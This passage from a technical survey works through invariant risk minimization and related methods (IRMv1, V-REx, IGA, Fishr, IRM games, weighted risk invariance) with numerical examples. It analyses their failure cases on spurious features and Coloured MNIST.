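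$$v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e$$

To prove this, suppose first that $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$ in every environment, with $v = \Phi^\top w$. The derivative of the risk with respect to $w$, which is $\Phi\nabla R^e(v)$, must then be zero. Multiplying on the left by $w^\top$ gives $w^\top\Phi\nabla R^e(v) = v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0$. For the converse, suppose that every gradient is orthogonal to $v$. We can choose a $\Phi$ that sends all the gradients to zero and keeps the direction of $v$, so some $w$ still satisfies $v = \Phi^\top w$. The derivative with respect to $w$ is zero in every environment, and $w$ is therefore optimal because the risk is convex.

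By the chain rule, $v \cdot \nabla R^e(v)$ is the derivative of $R^e(wv)$ with respect to the number $w$, taken at $w = 1$. This is where the test of scale comes from. With squared loss, the condition for each environment is a quadratic equation whose solutions form an ellipsoid through the origin. In the three-variable regression, with weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, it reads

$$\sigma^2\left[(a_1+a_2)^2 + a_2^2 - a_1 - 2a_2\right] + a_2^2 = 0$$

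The ellipses for $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ touch at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ and meet nowhere else. The first point is the rule that uses $X_1$ alone, and the second is the rule that always predicts zero, the same two rules that the exact constraint allows.

### The gradient form, with numbers

For squared loss and a single output, the derivative at $w = 1$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$, which is twice the residual, so its square is $4\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$. Unlike the residual, the derivative is defined for any differentiable loss, and IRMv1 uses its square as the penalty.

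For the rule that predicts $Y$ by $X_1$, the derivative is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[X_1 N_Y] = 0$, so the penalty is zero in both environments. The pooled ERM rule, $0.0625X_1 + 0.9375X_2$, has the derivative

$$\frac{225 - 15\sigma^2}{128}$$

which is 0.586 for $\sigma^2 = 10$ and −0.586 for $\sigma^2 = 20$. The penalty is about 0.34 in each environment. The signs mean that the ERM rule would improve in the first environment if its output were 1.5% smaller, and in the second if it were 0.8% larger. The two derivatives have to cancel, because ERM has already minimised the sum of the risks and could have rescaled its output to do so. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding them, so the disagreement between the environments survives. It is still a small signal to set against a training error that is sixteen times lower.

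With cross-entropy and two classes, the model's output is a logit $h$, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability $p$. The derivative is then $\mathbb{E}[h(p - Y)]$. On Coloured MNIST, a colour-only rule that gives the label suggested by the colour a probability of 85%, the pooled average, has a logit of 1.73 for one colour and −1.73 for the other. Its derivative is 0.087 in one training environment and −0.087 in the other, so its penalty is 0.0075 in each. A digit-only rule that gives the label suggested by the digit a probability of 75% has no penalty.

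For a model with many outputs, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply all of them by the same $w$. The penalty for each environment therefore still depends on a single number, which roughly measures whether the model is overconfident or underconfident there.

### What each step gives up

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, separate two kinds of loss by defining an intermediate version, IRM$_\mathcal{S}$. It restricts the classifier to a single number but keeps the requirement of a zero gradient as a hard constraint. IRMv1 also softens that requirement. The derivation involves five concessions in all:

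- A penalty allows some violation of the constraint wherever the saving in training loss is large enough. In the three-variable regression with exact expectations, even $\lambda$ = 100,000 leaves a weight of about 0.055 on $X_2$. (The sample program that Arjovsky and colleagues published for a similar regression uses this weight. It multiplies the training loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty as it is.)
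- A linear classifier is easier to satisfy than a flexible one. A representation that outputs zero for every input has no penalty, even if the average label differs between environments and the best constant prediction differs with it.
- The residual scales each feature's contribution by how much that feature varies, so a spurious feature with a small variance adds little to the penalty. The penalty is also not convex in general.
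- A single fixed number gives one equation per environment. A linear model with $d$ inputs and $m$ environments generally has a $(d-m)$-dimensional set of solutions, which is huge for images and two environments. The set can consist of separate pieces, one of them containing the rule that always predicts zero, so the starting point of training can affect the result.
- The proof that a single number is enough covers only linear models. For others, as Chen and colleagues point out, the predictors that satisfy the scalar constraint include all the invariant ones but can include more.

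Arjovsky and colleagues expected the training loss to rule out bad predictors that the penalty does not, such as the all-zero predictor. They left open whether some non-invariant predictors would keep both terms low, and later work found that some do.

Arjovsky and colleagues checked how close IRMv1 comes to the original condition on Coloured MNIST by plotting, for each environment, the share of images with label 1 at each value of the logit. The curves lay closer together for the IRMv1 network than for the ERM network. They still separated at extreme logits, which Arjovsky and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples there. The curves also showed that a linear classifier could not always express the relation between logit and label.

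### Estimating the penalty from minibatches

Networks usually train on minibatches, small random samples of the data. A minibatch gives an unbiased estimate $\hat{g}$ of the gradient $g$, but the square of that estimate is too large on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}^2] = g^2 + \text{Var}(\hat{g})$$

The extra term can reverse the ranking of two models. In the three-variable regression with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the rule that uses $X_1$ alone has a true penalty of zero, and the pooled ERM rule has a true penalty of 0.34. With minibatches of 100 examples, however, the squared minibatch gradient averages 4 for the $X_1$ rule and 1.07 for the ERM rule, because the ERM rule's prediction errors are much smaller. Minimising the squared minibatch gradient would therefore favour the ERM rule.

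Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing two independent minibatches from the same environment and multiplying their gradients. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}_1\hat{g}_2] = g^2$$

Their sample program shuffles each environment's examples, splits them into two halves, and multiplies the average gradients of the halves. The product can be negative, even though it estimates a non-negative quantity, and it can be very noisy. If the 100 examples above are split into halves of 50, the product for the $X_1$ rule has mean zero and a standard deviation of 8, while the optimiser has to detect a difference of 0.34.

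### V-REx: equal risks

A model that relies on a feature of varying reliability usually has a different risk in each environment. V-REx penalises that difference directly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* derives it from worst-case training, which considers only mixtures of the training environments with nonnegative weights. The paper's first method, MM-REx, allows negative weights down to a limit $q_{\min}$, as long as all the weights sum to 1:

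$$\max_{\sum_e q_e = 1,\; q_e \ge q_{\min}} \; \sum_e q_e R^e(f)$$

If colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one environment and 90% in the other, weights of −1 and 2 describe an environment where it agrees in 100%, and weights of 9 and −8 one where it agrees in none. With two environments and $q_{\min} = -k$, the maximum equals

$$\frac{R^1 + R^2}{2} + \left(k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left|R^1 - R^2\right|$$

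so MM-REx amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the difference in risk. V-REx, for "variance", uses a squared measure instead:

$$\sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\, \text{Var}\left(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\right)$$

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that this version was simpler, more stable and more effective. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) attributes the choice to a smoother optimisation landscape. With $\beta = 0$ the method is ERM, and as $\beta$ grows it concentrates on making the risks equal, even if that means raising the lowest one. This is useful on Coloured MNIST because a colour-only rule has different error rates in the training environments, while a digit-only rule has the same error rate in each.

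Equal risks can be enough to identify causes. "Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation" proves this for linear structural equation models, given three interventions on each input that set it to three different values. For any wrong set of coefficients, the risk is a quadratic function of the value set, and a quadratic takes the same value at no more than two points. The proof needs the noise in the label to be the same everywhere. The three-variable regression breaks this condition, and V-REx then selects the wrong rule:

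| Rule | Risk when σ² = 10 | Risk when σ² = 20 | IRMv1 penalty, both environments | Variance of the risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $X_1$ | 10 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Pooled ERM | 0.918 | 0.957 | 0.69 | 0.0004 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The only linear rule with equal risks here predicts $Y$ by $X_2$, the spurious variable, so increasing $\beta$ moves V-REx away from ERM and further towards this rule. The V-REx paper acknowledges that, in general, the method cannot distinguish a poor fit from unpredictable noise. V-REx also did badly in its experiments on linear models whose label noise differed between environments.

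V-REx can do better than IRMv1 when the environments also differ in how often each input occurs. Even under pure covariate shift, where IRM's constraint adds nothing to ERM, equalising risks can shift a limited model's fit towards the environment where it performs worst. The paper tested three variants of Coloured MNIST in which the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour, and V-REx was more accurate than IRMv1 on all three.

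### IGA and Fishr: matching gradients

Another group of penalties compares gradients with respect to the network's weights, which describe how each environment would change the model. The first of them, Inter-environment Gradient Alignment (IGA), comes from Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*. They look for the feature that carries the most information about the label among those whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. To make this trainable, they borrow an idea from meta-learning and model each environment's own predictor as the shared network after one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on that environment's data. If all environments have the same gradient, these predictors coincide. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\bar{g}$ for the average gradient over $m$ environments,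 the objective is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e R^e(\theta - \alpha\bar{g}) + \lambda\, \text{trace}\left(\text{Var}_e\left(\nabla_\theta R^e(\theta)\right)\right)$$

The trace adds up the variance of the gradient across environments, one weight at a time.

The worked example for IGA shows why the inner step matters. It resembles the three-variable regression, but all the noise has variance 1 and the environments differ in the strength of the link from $Y$ to $X_2$. The gradients agree across environments only at the weights $(2, 0)$, which predict twice $X_1$. The average gradient there is also $(2, 0)$, so a step with $\alpha = 0.5$ leads to $(1, 0)$, the correct rule. Without the inner step, the penalty would pull the weights towards the wrong scale. Short descriptions of IGA often leave this step out.

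In the original three-variable regression, the gradients agree only at the rule that predicts $Y$ by $X_2$, and the inner step only rescales that rule. IGA therefore fails there, as V-REx does. Koyama and Yamaguchi's theory assumes that the whole distribution of the label given the invariant feature stays the same, and they excluded from their tests a benchmark problem that violates this assumption.

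Koyama and Yamaguchi tested a harder version of Coloured MNIST, in which a blue channel shows whether the probability that the label was flipped is 25% or 75%. The digit is useful only in combination with the blue channel, and an ideal rule scores 75%. In the worst environment, IGA scored 59%, IRMv1 43% and ERM 18%. But IGA needed the full dataset at every training step. With smaller batches, random differences between the samples inflate the variance between environments, and they could not train a good invariant predictor. This prevented them from using larger image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

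An average gradient also hides how much the examples within an environment disagree. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compare that disagreement instead. Let $g^i_e$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ of environment $e$, and $g_e$ the average over the environment's $n_e$ examples. For every weight, the variance is

$$v_e = \frac{1}{n_e - 1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\left(g^i_e - g_e\right)^2$$

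and the penalty, with $\bar{v}$ for the average of $v_e$ over environments, is

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_e \left\| v_e - \bar{v} \right\|^2$$

The usual argument for this penalty is that if the loss around the trained weights curves gently in one environment and steeply in another, a small change to the weights may have little effect on the loss in the first but raise it sharply in the second. The second derivatives that describe this curvature take a lot of computation for a large network, but the gradient variance approximates the diagonal entries of their matrix, the Hessian. To save memory, Fishr often uses only the gradients of the final classification layer.

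This argument assumes that the trained weights are a local minimum of the risk in every environment. That assumption is much stronger than IRM's constraint, which applies only to the classifier. In the three-variable regression, the rule that uses $X_1$ alone meets IRM's constraint but is not a minimum over all the weights in either environment, since adding a little of $X_2$ would lower both risks.

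Fishr is also closer to V-REx than it looks. The gradient for the classifier's bias, the constant added to its output, is the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Ramé and colleagues prove that this part of the penalty compares the environments' mean squared errors, so it is a form of V-REx with a different loss. They describe the penalty on the rest of the classifier as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features.

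### IRM games: an equilibrium among classifiers

The constraint can also be enforced without a penalty weight. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives each environment its own classifier $w^e$, but every environment has to use the average of all of them:

$$w^{\text{av}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e w^e$$

Each environment is a player in a game. It chooses its own classifier $w^e$ to minimise its own risk under the average classifier, while the other environments' classifiers stay fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its risk by changing only its own classifier.

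If the players can choose any classifier, each can move the average to any classifier. An equilibrium therefore requires the average to be optimal in every environment, which is IRM's constraint. *Linear Regression Games* (2020) restates, for its linear setting, that the predictors built from equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors.

The three-variable regression shows what happens when a representation fails the constraint. Let the representation be the output of the pooled ERM rule and let each environment's classifier be a single number. Risk is lowest in the first environment when the average of the two numbers is 0.985, and in the second when it is 1.008. If each classifier is updated in turn to minimise its own environment's risk, the first number falls by 0.045 and the second rises by 0.045 in every round, so no equilibrium exists unless the numbers are bounded. If the representation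 is $X_1$, the best average is 1 in both environments, and any two numbers with that average are an equilibrium.

The classifiers don't have to be linear. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) describes this as an advantage over IRMv1 that brings the method closer to the exact objective. However, training has to find an equilibrium instead of a minimum, and as the example shows, players who respond to each other in turn may not converge.

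### The information bottleneck and fully informative features

All these methods rely on some disagreement between environments, but a spurious feature may not cause any. Suppose $X_1$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is $Y = X_1$. Let $X_2$ be $X_1$ multiplied by 2 or 3 at random, with different frequencies in each environment. In training, the sign of $X_1 + X_2$ and $X_1$ alone both predict the label without error in every environment, so both rules satisfy even the exact constraint. If $X_2$ later changes sign, the rule based on the sum is always wrong.

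This case is fully informative, meaning that the invariant feature contains all the information about the label that is in the input. Coloured MNIST is only partially informative, because the colour carries information about the label noise that the digit lacks. The fully informative case motivated a 2021 variant of IRM by Ahuja and co-workers, which adds an information bottleneck. Among the predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint with low risk, the bottleneck selects the one whose representation has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much information is needed to record its value. In the example, $X_1$ takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit, while the sum takes four values (±3 and ±4) and has a higher entropy, so the bottleneck selects $X_1$.

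Entropy is hard to estimate for a network's continuous outputs, so the trainable form penalises their variance. With $g^e$ again for the gradient that IRMv1 squares, the objective is

$$\sum_e \big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, g^e(\Phi)^2 \big) + \gamma\,\text{Var}(\Phi)$$

The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so reducing the variance lowers an upper bound on the entropy. But a network can also reduce the variance by shrinking its output without dropping any feature, and only the other two terms discourage this.

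### The methods side by side

| Method | Penalty or condition | What it equalises across environments | Main settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRMv1 | $\lambda\sum_e \lVert\nabla_{w\vert w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\rVert^2$ | The best scale of the output, fixed at 1 | $\lambda$ |
| V-REx | $\beta\,\text{Var}(R^1, \dots, R^m)$ | Risks | $\beta$ |
| IGA | $\lambda\,\text{trace}(\text{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta R^e))$, with the risk taken after an inner step | Average gradients | $\lambda$, step size $\alpha$, batch size |
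| Fishr | $\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_e\lVert v_e - \bar{v}\rVert^2$ | Variances of the gradients | $\lambda$, choice of layers |
| IRM games | Nash equilibrium under the average classifier | The best classifier | Update schedule, limits on the classifiers |
| Information bottleneck | IRMv1 penalty plus $\gamma\,\text{Var}(\Phi)$ | As IRMv1, with a preference for low entropy | $\lambda$, $\gamma$ |

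## Predictors that pass the relaxed test without being invariant

IRMv1 checks whether rescaling a model's output would lower the risk in any training environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that a predictor can pass this check perfectly and still rely on a spurious feature.

### Two noisy bits

Their example reduces Coloured MNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit $X_1$ represents the digit and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$. The bit $X_2$ represents the colour and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta_e$. Each environment is described by a pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$, in which only $\beta_e$ changes between environments. Chen and colleagues use the training environments (0.1, 0.11) and (0.1, 0.4).

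Take a predictor $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ and squared loss. The IRMv1 gradient is zero when $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$. With $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$, this becomes

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2$$

Here $a = 0.8$, and $b_e$ is 0.78 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. The two constraints are therefore

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 1.248\,w_1w_2 = 0.8\,w_1 + 0.78\,w_2$$

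$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 0.32\,w_1w_2 = 0.8\,w_1 + 0.2\,w_2$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.928\,w_1w_2 = 0.58\,w_2$, so either $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 0.625$. The case $w_2 = 0$ gives the zero predictor and $0.8X_1$, the two predictors the exact constraint allows. With $w_1 = 0.625$, both equations reduce to $w_2^2 = 0.109375$, so $w_2$ is 0.331 or −0.331. These two extra solutions use the spurious bit.

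| Predictor | Risk at (0.1, 0.11) | Risk at (0.1, 0.4) | Average training risk | Risk at (0.1, 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant: 0.8X₁ | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Spurious: 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ | 0.242 | 0.434 | 0.338 | 0.765 |
| Mirror image: 0.625X₁ − 0.331X₂ | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.662 | 0.235 |
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled ERM: 0.718X₁ + 0.208X₂ | 0.272 | 0.375 | 0.323 | 0.552 |

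The spurious predictor has a higher risk than the invariant one in the second training environment, but its advantage in the first is larger, so its average risk is lower. Both have zero penalty, so no value of $\lambda$ can make the IRMv1 objective lower for the invariant predictor. Compared with ERM, the constraint increases the weight on $X_2$ and raises the risk from 0.552 to 0.765 in an environment where the colour relation reverses. Kamath and colleagues traced the IRMv1 solution for a similar pair of environments, (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), and found that it relied more and more on $X_2$ as $\lambda$ grew.

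The damage affects the model's confidence but not its accuracy. The ERM, invariant and spurious predictors all have the same sign as $X_1$, so each classifies 90% of examples correctly in every environment.

The spurious predictor passes the test because its errors cancel. When both bits are +1, it outputs 0.956, while the average label is 0.973 in the first environment and 0.862 in the second. When $X_1$ is +1 and $X_2$ is −1, it outputs 0.294, while the average labels are 0.053 and 0.714. In each environment, the output is too high for one kind of input and too low for the other, and these errors offset each other so that rescaling the output doesn't help. The exact condition requires the average label at each output value to be the same in both environments, and 0.053 and 0.714 clearly differ. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) treats IRM's constraint as a proxy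 for invariance of the label's distribution given the representation, which requires agreement at every value of the representation.

### What more data and more environments can fix

The calculation above uses exact expectations, so unlimited data would not help. More environments of this kind would not help either, because for any fixed predictor the gradient is a linear function of $\beta_e$ plus a constant, and if it is zero at two values of $\beta_e$ it is zero at all of them. The spurious predictor therefore satisfies the scalar constraint in every environment with $\alpha = 0.1$, including the one where colour is wrong 90% of the time.

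Extra environments can only change which of the solutions has the lowest average risk. Of the four above, the spurious predictor has the lowest when the average $\beta_e$ is at most about 0.28, the invariant predictor when it is between 0.29 and 0.71, and the mirror image when it is at least about 0.72.

The extra solutions also exist only when the invariant bit is fairly reliable. In general, $w_2^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4a^2}$, which is positive only if $\alpha$ is below 0.146 or above 0.854. The original Coloured MNIST has $\alpha = 0.25$, so it happens to avoid this problem. With logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of failure for $\alpha$ below 0.077.

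The effect was milder in neural networks. Kamath and colleagues trained small networks on Coloured MNIST with squared loss and random hyperparameters, 100 times per method. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original task. In the version with $\alpha = 0.1$, the two had about the same test loss, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse. The predicted gap was clearer when the network processed digit and colour in separate branches, and clearest when colour was the invariant feature.

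Finite samples cause a different problem, because they can make even a truly invariant predictor fail a hard constraint. With environments (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3), the scalar constraint leads to the right predictor. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling error by shifting these probabilities slightly, to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302), and only the zero predictor still satisfied the constraint. IRMv1 gave similar results on both sets when $\lambda$ was small, but on the shifted set it jumped to the zero predictor once $\lambda$ was large enough. This problem should fade as the dataset grows, if $\lambda$ grows slowly enough with it.

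### Failures of the exact objective

Replacing the scalar test with the exact constraint rules out the spurious predictor in the two-bit example, but exact IRM can still choose badly between invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$. No invariant predictor can use both features, so IRM has to choose one.

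The values of $X_1$ are always equally likely. For $X_2$, the value 0 has probability $\tfrac{1}{3} + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ varies across environments between $-\tfrac{1}{6}$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}$. The predictor $0.3X_1$ has risk 0.94, and $0.3X_2$ has risk $0.94 + 0.18\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects $0.3X_2$. But as $\theta$ approaches $\tfrac{1}{3}$, $X_2$ is almost always 0, and the risk of this predictor approaches that of always predicting zero. Requiring the features to have the same distribution in every environment would prevent this mistake, but Kamath and colleagues consider that too strict because it is impossible to satisfy when the proportions of the labels vary.

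Even infinitely many training environments can also be unrepresentative. For example, a continuous series of environments could have $\beta_e$ rise from 0 to 0.3 while $\alpha$ stays at 0.1, and then have $\alpha$ change while $\beta_e$ stays at 0.3. Training on the whole first stretch covers infinitely many environments, and $0.8X_1$ is invariant across all of them, but it stops being invariant as soon as $\alpha$ changes.

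Kamath and colleagues prove a positive result for smoother families of environments, in which the probabilities are analytic functions of the environment's parameters. The values of an analytic function on any small region determine it everywhere. With finitely many possible inputs, almost any two environments are therefore enough to identify the predictors that satisfy the exact constraint in every environment of the family. For the scalar constraint, their general proof needs a whole region of training environments.

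### A tiny penalty and an ERM model at test time

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a more serious failure for nonlinear representations, which can affect accuracy as well as confidence. They keep the Gaussian features from their linear analysis, with $d_e$ spurious features centred at $y\mu_e$, but let the input be any invertible function of the features. They again assume unlimited data. In the simplified version of the theorem, the spurious features all have variance 1.

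Their construction starts by drawing a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon > 1$, around each training centre $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$. In high dimensions almost every sample from a Gaussian lies about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its centre, so the balls contain nearly all the training data. The share outside them is at most

$$p = \exp\left(-\tfrac{d_e}{8}\min\left(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\right)\right)$$

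If an input's spurious features lie inside one of the balls, the representation sets them to zero and keeps the invariant features. Otherwise it keeps all the features. The classifier on top is the one ERM would choose. The model therefore matches the best invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them.

Only inputs outside the balls contribute to the gradient, so the gradient is proportional to $p$ and the penalty to $p^2$, up to factors that depend on $\epsilon$, $d_e$ and the size of the means. This holds even though the theorem's penalty uses the gradient with respect to every coefficient of the classifier, a stricter test than IRMv1's derivative with respect to a single number.

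For example, with 100 spurious features and $\epsilon = 2$, $p$ is about four in a million, $p^2$ is about $10^{-11}$, and the balls have a radius of 14.1. If the centre of a test environment is 20 units from every training centre, a test example would have to land nearly six standard deviations closer to a training centre than expected to fall inside that centre's ball. The model therefore applies the ERM rule to practically all test examples, even though it looked invariant in training.

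If the spurious correlations also reverse, the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small allowance for examples that still land in a ball. This bound also assumes that the ERM classifier is reasonably well aligned with the best classifier for the spurious features in each training environment, and that the reversed spurious signal is strong enough to outweigh the invariant features.

In the linear case, more than $d_e$ environments were enough to avoid this problem, but in the nonlinear case the training environments have to roughly cover the space of possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM would then do just as well. They extend the result to V-REx and several other penalties.

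But the theorem only shows that such a predictor exists. A rule that switches at the edge of a ball is rather artificial, and the proof doesn't imply that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise the training ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the predictor should be taken seriously because the objective does little to rule it out. The ERM rule has lower risk outside the balls, which offsets some of the penalty, and distinguishing this predictor from the invariant one would require a number of samples exponential in $d_e$.

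### Small gradients and the Gram matrix

A small gradient can also be a poor guide to how much a better classifier would lower the risk. *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) starts from this problem and discusses counterexamples in which the IRMv1 penalty becomes arbitrarily small although the representation is not invariant. Its alternative penalty uses the Gram matrix of the representation, $G = \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$, which records how large the features are and how they vary together.

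Squared loss shows why this matrix matters. Let $r = Gw - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$ be the residual of the normal equations, whose squared length Arjovsky and colleagues use as the penalty for linear classifiers. The amount by which the risk of $w$ exceeds the lowest risk possible on the same features is

$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) - \min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) = r^\top G^{-1} r$$

If $G$ has a very small eigenvalue, $r$ can be tiny while this excess risk is large.

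The three-variable regression with the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$ and $w = (1, 0)$ is such a case. The residual approaches zero as $c$ does, but with $\sigma^2 = 10$ a retrained classifier could still reduce the risk from 10 to 0.91 for any nonzero $c$, so the excess risk stays at 9.09.

Weighting the residual by $G^{-1}$ therefore measures the violation accurately. It also prevents rescaling the features from lowering the penalty, because the excess risk doesn't depend on their scale. However, the measure is constant in $c$ until it drops to zero at $c = 0$, so its gradient doesn't lead gradient descent to shrink $X_2$, as the gradient of the unweighted residual does.

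This kind of correction would not help in the two-bit example, where the gradient is exactly zero and reweighting it changes nothing. It would help only partly with the ball construction, where the spurious features are nonzero for a share $p$ of the training data. The corresponding entries of $G$ are therefore also of order $p$, and dividing by them raises the penalty from order $p^2$ to order $p$. With 100 spurious features, the corrected penalty is much larger than the original but still only a few millionths, apart from constant factors.

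### When equal risks are the wrong test

V-REx fails on the three-variable regression because label noise differs between environments. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, show that it can fail even if the label depends on the invariant features in the same way in every environment. This requires both that some inputs have noisier labels than others and that the environments contain different proportions of those inputs.

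Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong for easy digits and 40% for hard ones, and that easy digits make up 80% of the first environment and 20% of the second. A rule that reads every digit correctly then has an error rate of 16% in the first environment and 34% in the second. A colour-only rule that is wrong 20% of the time in the first environment and 30% in the second has the same average error, 25%, but its error rates are closer together. If we measure risk by the error rate, the colour rule has the lower V-REx objective, even though only the digit has a stable relation to the label.

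Wong and colleagues built a version of Coloured MNIST along these lines and compared the V-REx penalties for two rules, one based only on the digit and the other only on colour. When both environments had the same mix of digits, the penalties were 0 for the digit rule and 0.0054 for the colour rule. When the mix differed, the penalty was 0.0011 for the digit rule and only 0.0004 for the colour rule, even though the colour rule is the wrong one.

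Their remedy weights each example by how common its invariant features are in the other environment. For environments $i$ and $j$, with $p_i$ and $p_j$ for the densities of the invariant features $x_{\text{inv}}$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[p_j(x_{\text{inv}})\,\ell(f(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_j\left[p_i(x_{\text{inv}})\,\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

A predictor that uses only invariant features always satisfies the condition, because both sides weight each value of $x_{\text{inv}}$ by $p_ip_j$. In the digit example, easy digits get the weight 0.8 × 0.2 and hard digits get 0.2 × 0.8, and the weighted error is 0.08 in both environments. Wong and colleagues also prove that, for a linear regression model with enough sufficiently varied environments, any linear predictor that satisfies the condition ignores the spurious features.

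On the image version of their task, accuracy changed as follows when the mix of digits began to differ between environments:

| Method | Same mix of digits | Different mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRMv1 | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risks | 75.1% | 74.7% |

IRMv1 also lost accuracy. Wong and colleagues attribute this to IRMv1 needing more data under such a shift, whereas V-REx has the wrong target however much data it gets. They selected every model using validation data from the test environment, so all these figures are probably higher than a user without such data could expect.

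The weighted condition is circular because computing the weights requires the density of the invariant features, the same features the method is meant to find. Wong and colleagues alternate between estimating the densities and training the predictor, but do not guarantee that this converges. If the environments do not overlap in the invariant features, the weights are zero and the method reduces to ERM.

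### Adding equal risks to IRMv1

Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, respond to IRMv1's failures with a "reciprocal twin" of IRM. Chen and colleagues instead add the V-REx penalty to the IRMv1 penalty and call the result IRMX. They state in Proposition 1 that, for the two-bit family with any fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, IRMX recovers the same invariant predictors as the exact constraint.

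The reason is easy to see for predictors of the form $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ with squared loss. Any predictor that satisfies the scalar constraint has the risk

$$R^e = 1 - a\,w_1 - b_e\,w_2$$

Since $b_e$ differs between environments, the risks are equal only if $w_2 = 0$. That leaves $0.8X_1$ and the zero predictor in the example above, and the first has the lower risk. Without the restriction to weighted sums, more predictors have a zero gradient and equal risks, and the training loss is needed to exclude them. One is $0.4X_1 + 0.4$, whose risk is 0.68 in every environment, against 0.36 for $0.8X_1$.

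The result depends heavily on the two-bit family, in which $\alpha$ never changes, so the invariant predictor has the same risk in every environment. In the three-variable regression, each of the two linear predictors that pass the scalar test has a risk that differs across environments, so a strong V-REx penalty would penalise the correct predictor. The same conflict arises in Wong and colleagues' setting. Even where the proposition applies, it describes which predictors the combined objective favours but not how to reach them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a second penalty can make tuning harder, and they developed a separate optimiser to address this.

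## Why the penalty and the empirical risk conflict

Papers on IRM often say that the invariance penalty and the training loss conflict, but they use "conflict" to describe several different problems. An invariant predictor usually has a higher training loss than the ERM solution. Training with a finite penalty weight usually doesn't fully reach the invariant predictor. The gradients of the two terms can also point in opposing directions during training. Finally, some trade-offs between the two terms can't be reached with any choice of weight.

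### What invariance costs in training loss

ERM minimises the training loss over all predictors, and IRM minimises it over only the invariant ones, so IRM's training loss can never be lower than ERM's. In the three-variable regression, the risk summed over the two environments is 1.875 for the ERM rule and 30 for the rule that uses $X_1$ alone.

On Coloured MNIST we can work out the lowest possible cross-entropy for each type of rule. A colour-only rule does best by giving the label suggested by the colour a probability of 85%, the pooled average. Its expected loss is then $-0.85\ln 0.85 - 0.15\ln 0.15$, or about 0.42. The same calculation for the other rules gives:

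| Rule | Lowest training loss | Training accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour and digit together | 0.35 | 85% |
| Colour only | 0.42 | 85% |
| Digit only | 0.56 | 75% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

A model that uses both digit and colour is no more accurate than one that uses colour alone, but its loss is lower because it can be more confident when the two agree. Compared with guessing, the digit-only rule reduces the loss by less than two fifths as much as ERM can.

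For cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers, the cost has an exact expression. If $\Phi$ is the best invariant representation, the gap between the two minimum losses on the pooled data is

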